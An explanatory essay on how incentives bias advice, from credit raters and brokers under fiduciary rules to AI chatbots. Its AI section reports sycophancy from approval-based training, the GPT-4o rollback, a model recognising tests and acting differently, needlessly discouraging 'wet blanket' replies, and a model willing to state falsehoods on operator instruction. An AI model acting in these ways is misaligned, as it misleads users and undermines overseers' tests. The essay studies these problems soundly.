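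They suggest that competition may have weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $5 million by inflating a rating, with a 10% chance that investors find out and stop trusting it. If its future profits are worth $60 million, the expected cost of inflating the rating is $6 million, which is more than the agency would gain. If a rival takes a third of those profits, the expected cost falls to $4 million, and the agency can expect to make money by inflating the rating. The rival may also increase the temptation, because a company unhappy with its rating can take its business there.

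Economists disagree about whether credit rating agencies inflate ratings to win business. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the Fitch evidence and weighs this view against the opposing one, that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings. A study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings.

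### When does competition improve advice?

Competition encourages advisers to supply whatever their clients reward. Whether the advice improves depends on what clients want and whether they can recognise it.

| What the client is buying | What the client wants | Can the client recognise it? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life insurance advice in India | A suitable policy | More easily if another agent points out mistakes | Better advice |
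| Guesses of strangers' weights in Moore's experiment | An accurate guess | Only after paying | More overconfidence |
| An emissions test | A pass | Yes | More false passes |
| A credit rating | A high rating | Yes | Higher, less accurate ratings, though economists dispute this |

Competition is most likely to help when clients want the truth and soon find out whether they got it, or when a rival can show them what the first adviser got wrong. If clients want the truth but cannot recognise it, advisers may compete to sound certain or agreeable. If clients want a favourable certificate, competition makes it easier to find someone to issue one.

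People who sell certificates have less reason to protect their credibility when the law requires the certificate, because clients then need it even if nobody believes it. A New York driver needs a pass whether or not anyone thinks the test was honest, and many pension funds and insurers must follow rules based on credit ratings. Fixed prices can make this worse because, as Bennett and colleagues point out, stations that cannot attract drivers with a lower price have more reason to offer an easy test.

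In court, rival experts work for opposing clients, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. This can help a jury, but their biases don't necessarily cancel out. Pacific Standard mentions research suggesting that jurors in sexual predator cases trust the defence's experts less than the prosecution's. So even if both experts are equally biased towards their own side, the jury may favour the prosecution.

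For emissions tests, Barahona and colleagues recommend a single firm in each area, chosen by competitive bidding. Firms would still compete on price, but for the government's contract rather than for drivers' business. Drivers could be worse off if a station with no rivals became slow or careless. In Chile, inspections took 26% less time after a competitor arrived, though the stations may have saved some of that time by checking cars less thoroughly.

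## Are AI advisers under the same pressures?

Companies train AI advisers partly on human approval, so an AI adviser can tell people what they want to hear for much the same reason as a doctor whose pay depends on ratings. This tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the facts support is usually called sycophancy. The system need not want anyone's approval, since training makes agreeable answers more likely either way.

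### How approval gets into the system

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

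Some of the scores come from people's choices. Typically, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, mentions workers who help improve the models through "preference selection". People can't rate every answer that a model writes during training, so companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r, fitted so that

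probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the sixty-year-old who wants to move her retirement savings into a technology fund asks a chatbot instead of a human adviser. The chatbot could encourage her (answer A) or warn her (answer B). If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward model will learn to score A higher than B by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

Training can turn that mild preference into a near certainty. A common method rewards the model for high scores but penalises it for drifting far from its original answers, with a constant β setting the strength of the penalty. The optimal balance multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. If the model originally gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of A become about 58 to 1. Fewer than 2% of users would then get the warning,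 although 40% of raters preferred it. Actual training stops short of this optimum and mixes in other scores, so the effect is usually weaker.

Approval is a good guide when raters can check the answer, as with simple arithmetic. Advice is a credence good, so raters may not know whether the technology fund is a bad idea. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without being better. Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button also have savings at stake and a reason to resent a warning, which paid raters do not.

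### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began using those clicks as an additional score in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. By OpenAI's account, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company already combined many scores, covering such things as whether answers were correct, safe and helpful. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose training scores each answer out of ten for soundness and for user approval, and gives approval a weight w:

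total score = (1 − w) × soundness + w × approval

Suppose the warning about the technology fund gets 8 for soundness and 4 for approval, and the encouraging answer gets 5 and 9. If w, the weight on approval, is 0.2, the warning scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8, but if w is 0.5, the encouraging answer does, by 7 to 6. The ranking changes when w passes 0.375, which can happen without anyone deciding that flattery is acceptable or even noticing the change.

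OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some of the company's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the concerns of the testers, who were best placed to judge the advice, and released the update. It later called that decision wrong.

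By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its later account, it was more tentative about causes, saying that several changes, including better use of fresh data and of what ChatGPT remembers about each user, may each have played a part.

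The withdrawal also suggests that flattery benefits a company only up to a point. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up about it, so flattery can embarrass a company when it is obvious enough. A milder version might have gone unnoticed.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to be an average gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher.

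Cheng and colleagues also took questions from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They picked 2,000 posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, which included putting a former supervisor's signature on new work.

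The Reddit figure probably includes some ordinary misjudgement as well as sycophancy. The writer of every post in the set had been judged to be in the wrong, so a model could err only in the writer's favour. Giving the models the other person's version of the same quarrel would help tell the two apart, because a sycophantic model would tend to side with whoever was asking.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people talked to an AI model about a quarrel from their own lives, and the model either took their side or told them they were wrong.

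| Effect of the agreeable AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. About 75% of those who had received critical AI replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. Yet participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and when the quarrels were real, they were 13% more willing to return to the model that agreed with them.

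That gives AI companies a stronger reason to please users than Schoar and Sun found for financial advisers. The advisers' clients disliked unwelcome advice but were not clearly less willing to come back. People may mind criticism of their conduct more than criticism of their investments. Participants also did not recognise the flattery, and many described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

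Knowing that the advice came from an AI system did not protect participants from its influence. They trusted a reply more when Cheng and colleagues said a person had written it, but the reply affected their judgement of the quarrel no more than when they thought an AI system had written it.

These experiments compared an AI that approved with one that disapproved, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them humble. Reddit's readers had already judged who was at fault in the imagined quarrels, but nobody knew who was at fault in the real ones, so some participants may have been right to refuse to apologise.

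*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral AI for comparison instead. In five studies with 3,075 participants, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to affirm users' views or to stay impartial, and in two of the studies they added a version that challenged users. After one conversation, people rated the sycophantic version much higher than the impartial one for emotional support and recognition of their strengths, but no higher for practical advice. Those who talked to the sycophantic version also expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

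In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's view less, than one with the neutral version. This suggests that criticism accounts for part of what Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different things.

In the longest of the five studies, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, often involving something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Compared with users of the neutral version, they reported stronger intentions to act on the advice and slightly less satisfaction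 with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people.

These effects are small, and the researchers chose topics on which flattery was likely to matter. They found no sign that three weeks of affirmation made people less willing to admit they might be wrong, or led them to rate themselves more favourably against the average person. Over months or years, the effects could grow, or fade as the novelty wears off.

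In the last study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the votes, mostly because people felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. About 45% preferred one of the other versions, so there is some demand for a blunter adviser.

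### Has sycophancy fallen?

Cheng and colleagues included GPT-4o among their models, and Ibrahim and colleagues told an old version of GPT-4o to be agreeable, so their results are better evidence of how sycophancy affects people than of how sycophantic current models are.

The companies' own tests point to large improvements since 2025. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a listing of test results, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5, compared with 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model (64% lower) and 4 for the version that reasons at length (72% lower). Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than its earlier Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), a check of the companies' claims. In June 2026 Anthropic reported another marked improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, but what it calls "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly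 discouraging or preachy, had become slightly more common. The two measures need to be read together, because an adviser can lower its sycophancy score by disagreeing with everyone.

At least one other test is less encouraging. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, listed in April 2026, shows sycophancy rates of 34% for GPT-4o and 53% for both the newer GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If each rate comes from 100 separate cases, the 19-point gap is probably more than chance, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 33 points. A single small test is weak evidence against the companies' figures, and it may measure different behaviour, but it is a reason to doubt that every kind of sycophancy has fallen in every company's models.

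Mystery shoppers can expose bad advice because advisers take them for ordinary clients, but AI models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that examine a model's internal workings. In 43% of test conversations, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models flatter less when they recognise a test, the scores will understate how much they flatter in ordinary use.

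Models also face more pressure to please in ordinary use than in a short test. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations with Claude, which found that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice and that users could push the model towards validating them. Obvious flattery like GPT-4o's has very probably become rarer in the leading companies' models. It is less certain how often those models now give way to a user who argues with them for an hour.

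### Advertising and sales

Sycophancy biases advice towards the user's wishes. Advertising and sales can create conflicted loyalty by biasing it towards whoever pays the AI company. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users, and said that the advertisements would be separate from the answers and would not influence them.

If a company keeps such a promise, advertisers can't buy its recommendations. But a company that sells advertising earns more when people use its product more, and agreeable answers seem to bring people back. The Indian insurance agents who backed a customer's mistaken preference were in a similar position, because pleasing the customer was how they earned a commission. Subscriptions create a milder incentive, because a subscriber who rarely uses the chatbot still pays, though one who takes offence may cancel.

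The conflict is more direct when a retailer runs the adviser. Amazon, which launched an AI shopping assistant called Rufus in 2024, makes money from its own sales, the fees it charges other sellers and advertising on its site. Such a retailer may earn more from one product than from another that would suit the customer better.

Inderst and Ottaviani's model of commissions applies here with little change. Suppose a retailer earns $12 on coffee machine A and $6 on coffee machine B, and an unsuitable recommendation costs it $10 in returns and lost goodwill. The cut-off for recommending A is

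q* = 1/2 − (12 − 6) / (2 × 10) = 0.2

so the retailer gains by recommending A unless B is more than four times as likely to suit the customer. A coffee machine is at least an experience good, and a customer who dislikes it can send it back. With vitamin pills or an extended warranty, the buyer may never learn that the advice was poor, so a bad recommendation costs the retailer much less and the cut-off falls further.

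If a retailer trained a shopping assistant on which answers led to a purchase, the training would favour persuasive answers, just as training on thumbs-up clicks favours agreeable ones. The assistant could then mislead customers without anyone at the company ordering it to. If a shopping agent places the order itself, the customer may also never see the products it passed over.

Shoppers generally know that a sales assistant works for the shop, but they may be less wary of a chatbot, particularly one that runs on a general-purpose model they already trust elsewhere. A business that builds an adviser on someone else's model usually controls it through a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. A bank could use one to instruct the model to falsely describe the bank's own funds as the cheapest available. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more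 willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that instructed it to make false statements when the harm seemed low. The harm might seem low in any one conversation if the customer would pay an extra half a per cent a year in fees.

### How AI advisers differ from human ones

The Canadian financial advisers in Linnainmaa and colleagues' records had about 120 clients each. In April 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If a bad update had made ChatGPT give one in a thousand of them approval when they needed a warning, 500,000 people would have received bad advice within a week. Human advisers make mistakes too, but they don't all start making the same new mistake at the same time.

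Shared mistakes also weaken the usual protection of a second opinion. A patient who doubts one doctor can see another with different training, but someone who asks the same chatbot again is consulting the same adviser. Trying another company's chatbot may help less than it seems to, since Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in models from every company they tested. But a correction can spread as fast as an error. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic model for everyone in about a day, while the surgeons in Michigan took a year to cut their opioid prescriptions by about a third.

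AI advisers are also much easier to test. Kravitz and colleagues had to train actors and send them to doctors, who could each see only a few of them. Anthropic runs about 4,100 simulated conversations with each new model, based on about 2,100 scenarios. One AI model plays the user and another scores the result. In the September 2026 tests, both were Claude models, which might share the blind spots of the model they were testing. An outside tester could repeat many of the conversations and have a different judge score them.

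An AI adviser can answer the same client twice without remembering the first conversation, which a human adviser cannot do, so a tester can check separately for client-pleasing and conflicted loyalty. The tester can ask about the technology fund once as an excited client and once as a suspicious one, keeping every other detail the same. If the recommendation follows the client's mood, the system is sycophantic. To check for conflicted loyalty, the tester can then delete an instruction to promote the fund and see whether the advice changes.

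The remaining thought experiment is to consider what advisers would choose for themselves. It has no good equivalent for AI systems, which have no savings for researchers to examine. The nearest substitute may be to ask the system the question without revealing what the user hopes to hear. If it still recommends the technology fund, its mistake looks more like honest error than an attempt to please the user.

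Some AI advisers remember past conversations, so one system can behave slightly differently with each client. Tests with a blank account can therefore miss what regular users experience. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a general effect. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study could not measure the effect of memory, because participants started afresh in every conversation.

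A doctor or broker who gives bad advice can lose their licence and livelihood. An AI system has neither, so a penalty can work only through the company that makes or deploys it, and legal proposals for AI advisers have to start there. Bad advice may be slow to hurt the company, because users who follow it often can't tell that it was bad.

But the company has far more control over its adviser than a hospital has over its doctors. A hospital can train its doctors to explain a refusal, but some will still give in to an angry patient when they are tired. An AI company can change how its adviser behaves in every conversation at once, through new training or, as OpenAI did on that Sunday night, new instructions. It can use this control to make the adviser more candid or to keep people talking for longer.

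After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would let users choose among several default personalities. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that this will reduce sycophancy, because so many people pick the agreeable version. A company could instead let users choose the tone of the advice but not its substance. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm, human-sounding reply affected people's view of a quarrel as much as a neutral reply with the same message did, so an adviser could be warm and still tell people they were wrong.

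## Have fiduciary rules improved financial advice?

A fiduciary duty makes an unsuitable sale more costly to the adviser. In the first example of Inderst and Ottaviani's model, the adviser recommends the product with the higher commission whenever it has more than a 40% chance of being the better one. If a fiduciary duty doubled the cost of an unsuitable sale, this threshold would rise to 45%. Banning commissions would raise it to 50% and remove the bias.

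Governments have tried both, and have also made advisers disclose their conflicts of interest so that clients can allow for them. The best evidence on fiduciary duty comes from American sales of annuities, which are contracts that turn savings into retirement income. The duty modestly improved the annuities that brokers sold and reduced the number of firms selling them.

### Advisers and brokers

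US federal law has imposed a fiduciary duty on registered investment advisers since 1940, but it exempts brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to buying and selling securities and who charge nothing extra for it, as the Fifth Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce of the USA v. United States Department of Labor* (2018) explains. Brokers now do much the same work as advisers, but for decades they only had to recommend "suitable" products. If two annuities both suited a client, a broker could recommend the worse one because it paid a higher commission.

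Retirement savings come under a further law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. In 1975 the Department of Labor decided that an adviser was a fiduciary under this law only if they met five conditions. They had to advise on investments, do so regularly, have a mutual agreement with the retirement plan, provide a primary basis for its decisions and tailor the advice to its needs. A broker who advised a retiring worker once, on moving a lifetime's savings out of an employer's plan, was not a fiduciary because the advice was not regular.

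### Three attempts to hold brokers to a higher standard

In 2016 the Department of Labor dropped the requirements that advice be regular and a primary basis for decisions, so almost anyone paid for recommending a retirement investment to a particular person would have become a fiduciary. Brokers could still take commissions, but generally only if they signed a contract promising loyalty and prudence, which clients could enforce in court.

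Business groups sued, and in March 2018 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down. Bloomberg Law's *Obama-Era Fiduciary Rule Vacated by the Fifth Circuit* (2018) reports that the vote was 2–1 and that another appeals court had upheld the rule two days earlier. The majority held that Congress had used "fiduciary" in its established sense, meaning someone in a special relationship of trust and confidence, and that this did not describe most salespeople. The majority also worried about people with small accounts, who trade rarely and may find commissions cheaper than a yearly fee. MetLife, AIG and Merrill Lynch had already left parts of the market.

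The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, took a milder approach. Its Regulation Best Interest, in effect since June 2020, requires brokers to act in a customer's best interest when making a recommendation and not to put their own interests first. Firms must disclose conflicts of interest and limit those arising from financial incentives, but brokers may still earn commissions. About 2,183 firms have to comply, according to the SEC's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities Submission for OMB Review Comment Request Extension* (May 2026).

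In 2024 the Department of Labor tried again, with a rule that would have covered one-time advice about moving retirement savings. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July, before it took effect. On 17 March 2026 one of those courts cancelled it in an unopposed *Order and Final Judgment* (2026). The next day the US Department of Labor (2026) removed the rule from the federal code, restored the 1975 test and said it had no current plans to write a replacement.

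| Rule | Standard for brokers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's 1975 test | Fiduciary for retirement advice, if all five conditions are met | In force again |
| Labor's 2016 rule | Fiduciary for nearly all paid retirement advice | Struck down in 2018 |
| SEC's Regulation Best Interest | Customer's best interest at the time of each recommendation | In force |
| Labor's 2024 rule | Fiduciary for more retirement advice, including one-time advice | Cancelled in March 2026 |

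### Annuities sold on either side of a state border

Schoar found that fiduciaries gave less biased advice than brokers, but the reason could be either the duty itself or differences in who chooses each job. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) avoids this problem by using differences in state law, since courts in only some states have ruled that brokers owe their clients a fiduciary duty.

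The researchers obtained records of the deferred annuities that one of America's five largest annuity companies sold between 2013 and 2015. A deferred annuity grows for some years before paying an income. Variable annuities invest the client's money in a choice of funds, often with complicated optional guarantees. Fixed indexed annuities pay a return linked to a market index such as the S&P 500, with capped gains and protection against losses. The company offered the same products on the same terms through every adviser, so any difference in quality came from which products the advisers sold.

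Bhattacharya and colleagues compared counties on either side of borders where brokers' legal duty changed. Neighbouring counties can still differ, so the researchers used a second group of sellers as a check. These sellers were registered as both brokers and investment advisers, and owed a federal fiduciary duty on both sides of the border. If something other than brokers' legal duty made annuity sales better on one side, it should have improved the second group's sales too. The calculation is

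effect of the duty = change in brokers' returns across the border − change in the other group's returns

A 2023 draft of the paper gives detailed results from 22,472 sales. Risk-adjusted returns on the annuities that brokers sold were 0.20 percentage points a year higher where brokers had a fiduciary duty. Returns on the annuities that the other group sold were 0.06 points lower in those same places, a difference that chance could explain. The gap between the two results puts the effect of the duty at about 0.25 points, which is also the published figure, with a 95% range of roughly 0.03 to 0.47.

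The average risk-adjusted return was 2.8% a year, and an extra 0.25 percentage points a year would add about $8,600 to a $100,000 investment over 20 years. By an estimate that ideas42 cited, conflicted advice costs American savers one percentage point a year, about four times that increase, though the estimate covers other kinds of investment.

Brokers with a fiduciary duty sold fewer variable annuities and more fixed indexed ones. When they sold a variable annuity, it tended to offer more funds and better-rated ones. Simply comparing brokers with sellers who always had a fiduciary duty would have hidden this, because those sellers sold variable annuities more often (90% of their sales, against 79% for brokers). That may be partly because their clients were older and invested more.

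The comparison would fail if careful clients sought out brokers with a fiduciary duty. That seems unlikely, since research for the SEC suggests that clients often can't tell brokers from investment advisers, and many assume that all advisers are fiduciaries. The research also fits poorly with the Fifth Circuit's argument that customers don't place the kind of trust in brokers that makes someone a fiduciary. Many customers seem to trust their brokers that way, even if the brokers have no fiduciary duty to them.

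The study's return calculations also assume that clients will make the best use of their annuities' options, which many won't. When the researchers allowed for some clients cashing in early, average returns fell, but the effect of the duty was almost unchanged, at 0.23 points. The records cover only one company's annuities, so they can't show whether a client would have done better with an index fund and no annuity.

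### Did the duty improve advice or drive out bad firms?

On the downside, Bhattacharya and colleagues found 16% fewer broker firms in counties where the duty applied. The average county had about three such firms, so this is a loss of roughly one firm for every two counties. Most of the effect was among local firms. The total number of firms, including those whose advisers were already fiduciaries, fell by about 9%, which could be due to chance. An undated draft reports that clients bought no fewer annuities.

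Opponents of fiduciary rules say the rules mainly add costs, such as lawyers, record-keeping and compliance training, that a firm has to pay however good its advice is. Supporters say the rules make bad advice more expensive for the firm, because a client who receives it is more likely to win compensation. Either effect could raise the average quality of advice. For example, if three firms sell annuities that return 2%, 3% and 4%, and higher overheads close the first firm, the average return rises from 3% to 3.5% even though neither of the other firms has improved.

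Bhattacharya and colleagues' model distinguishes the two effects by the best advice on offer. If a rule only adds overheads, some firms close and the rest advise as before, so nobody in the example would sell an annuity that returns more than 4%. If a rule makes bad advice more expensive to give, firms have a reason to improve, and better firms may enter the market as worse ones leave. Sales of unusually good products can then become more common.

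Sales with unusually high returns were more common where brokers had a fiduciary duty. There, 3.3% of brokers' sales returned at least one percentage point more than was normal for comparable sales, compared with 1.3% where brokers had no such duty. The share returning at least two points more was 1.6% with the duty and 0.6% without it. Among sellers who were fiduciaries on both sides of the border, these shares hardly differed between the two sides.

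A second, less conclusive test compared the annuities that the same firm sold on each side of a border. If the duty leads firms to improve their advice, they should sell better annuities on the side where it applies. The test found no such difference in risk-adjusted returns, although most other features of the annuities were better there. The test would be weak if few firms operate on both sides, but the result leaves some doubt about how much individual firms changed.

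In the full model, fitted to the data, the higher cost of advising badly accounted for nearly all the improvement in advice, and higher overheads accounted for nearly all the loss of firms. Firm closures produced only about 2% of the improvement. In simulations, stricter versions of the duty kept improving advice while deterring more firms. Simply barring the worst firms did less good, because it gave the remaining firms no reason to change.

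These simulations go beyond any rule in the data, and a new rule might not combine the two effects in the same proportions. The 2023 draft mentions critics of Regulation Best Interest who think it gives brokers too little guidance to change their advice. If they are right, firms may be paying for compliance without giving clients much better advice. The sales in this study took place at least four years before that regulation began, so they can't show whether the critics are right.

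### What happened when a stricter rule was on its way

The 2016 rule seems to have changed what brokers sold even though it never fully took effect. Insurers usually pay brokers more to sell the more expensive variable annuities. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) found that variable annuity sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

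After the Department of Labor proposed its fiduciary rule, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion in the first quarter of 2015 to $26 billion a year later. The department didn't issue the final rule until April 2016, so brokers and insurers must have begun to adjust before they had to.

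Anything else that made variable annuities less attractive that year could have contributed to the $6 billion fall in total sales. It would not so easily explain why sales of the expensive ones fell much further, or why sales became more sensitive to expenses. The effect of the fall on savers is less clear. Some may have bought something cheaper, and others may have received no advice and left their money in cash.

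### Britain's ban on commissions

Since the start of 2013, Britain has banned financial advisers from taking commission from product providers on new sales of most retail investments. Advisers must agree a fee with the client instead. The same reforms, called the Retail Distribution Review, also raised the qualifications advisers need.

The consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the results for Britain's financial regulator in 2014. It found that advisers recommended fewer of the products that had paid high commissions, and that more money went into cheap funds, including index funds. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions. But some advisers raised their own charges, so clients with cheaper products did not always pay less in total.

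People with little to invest had more trouble finding an adviser. The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, as several large banks stopped advising ordinary customers. Some advisers probably left because of the new examinations rather than the ban. The *Financial Advice Market Review*, which the British government and the regulator published in 2016, reported that the share of advice firms that asked clients to have at least £100,000 to invest had risen from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. A fee of several hundred pounds is a lot to pay for advice on £5,000 of savings, whereas the old commission was easy to overlook.

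Access later recovered a little. In the regulator's surveys, the share of adults who had received financial advice in the previous year rose from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020. Britain changed the rules for the whole country at once, so, unlike at the American state borders, there is no group of unaffected savers to compare with.

*The Market for Conflicted Advice* (Chang and Szydlowski, 2020) gives a theoretical reason for caution about such bans. In its model, advisers compete for clients who differ in how much they know. Banning conflicted fees gives clients better information but leaves them no better off overall, whereas teaching the least informed clients more about finance does help. The British results fit the prediction that a ban gives clients better information. Whether they also fit the prediction that clients end up no better off depends on how many people lost advice that would have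 helped them, which nobody has measured well.

### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Disclosure is cheaper than a ban and lets small savers keep their advisers. But it works only if clients adjust by about the right amount for the adviser's conflict of interest and advisers don't change their advice in response.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers, who could inspect the jar closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Some guessers knew that their adviser wanted a high guess.

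| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| For a high guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made people more sceptical. They guessed about $6 below the advice when they knew of the conflict and about $3 below when they didn't. But advisers had raised their figures by $4, so the warning made people's guesses worse.

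The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected clients to discount their advice, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The researchers also suspected that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once the client had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports their further experiments, in which people thought biased advice less unethical when the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

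Clients may also find it awkward to act on a disclosure. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or people could decide in private.

Other experiments have found better results for disclosure. Ismayilov and Potters reported their result in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013). Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when clients could also pay to have a biased adviser penalised. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and more of them turned it down if they would have to disclose it. The coin-jar advisers could neither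 turn down the conflict nor be punished for bias. An adviser who can switch to charging a flat fee, or who fears a complaint, may respond differently to a disclosure rule.

Disclosure can also shift conflicted advice to other products. When India required insurance agents to disclose their commissions on one type of policy, Anagol and colleagues found that agents became less likely to recommend it and turned to products whose commissions they did not have to disclose. Regulation Best Interest requires firms to limit the incentives that create conflicts, as well as disclose them.

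### Failures the rules may miss

All these rules address conflicted loyalty. Of the three advisers described earlier who told a sixty-year-old client to buy the technology fund, the second did so for the 3% commission. A fiduciary duty forbids recommending the fund for that reason, a ban removes the commission, and a disclosure rule at least requires the adviser to tell the client about it.

An adviser who has put their own savings into the fund they recommend has no conflict to disclose and believes the advice is good. A fiduciary also owes a duty of care, so the client might win a claim if the adviser never asked when she planned to retire. But if most advisers sincerely prefer expensive funds, as many of the Canadian advisers seem to, recommending one meets the profession's usual standard.

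An adviser who privately thinks the fund is too risky, but agrees to it for fear of losing the account, is probably breaking the duty, though this will be hard to prove. Clients enforce the duty after the event, through complaints, arbitration and lawsuits. This client will be grateful if the fund goes up. If it falls, the adviser can point out that she asked for it, and the file is unlikely to mention the warning the adviser withheld. Neither a ban on commissions nor a disclosure rule would change anything, because the adviser already charges a flat fee.

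The rules may still reduce these failures indirectly. A ban on commissions could help where advisers agree with clients to secure a sale, as the Indian insurance agents did. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that a fiduciary duty can lead firms to invest in training or software that tells advisers more about the products, which could correct some honest errors. The sales records they studied can't show why brokers had been selling worse annuities. Some brokers may have wanted the commission, while others may have gone along with clients who had watched the stock market rise and found variable annuities appealing.

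## Could a fiduciary duty bind the makers of AI advisers?

A fiduciary duty modestly improved the annuities that American brokers sold, but the law doesn't generally impose one on the company behind a chatbot. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For*, points out that a chatbot could therefore favour an advertiser over a user without the user knowing. Legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether technology companies should owe such a duty, and several now propose it for AI. A duty of loyalty would clearly forbid a company from taking a sponsor's money to steer its users. It might also forbid flattery, depending on why the company's system flatters users.

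### Information fiduciaries

The law stops doctors and lawyers from using their clients' secrets against those clients. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, proposed extending this rule to online services. A company such as Facebook would become an "information fiduciary", barred from using what it knew about people against their interests even if its terms of service made no such promise. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, writing for TeachPrivacy, traces the idea to Ian Kerr in 2001 and to his own 2004 book.

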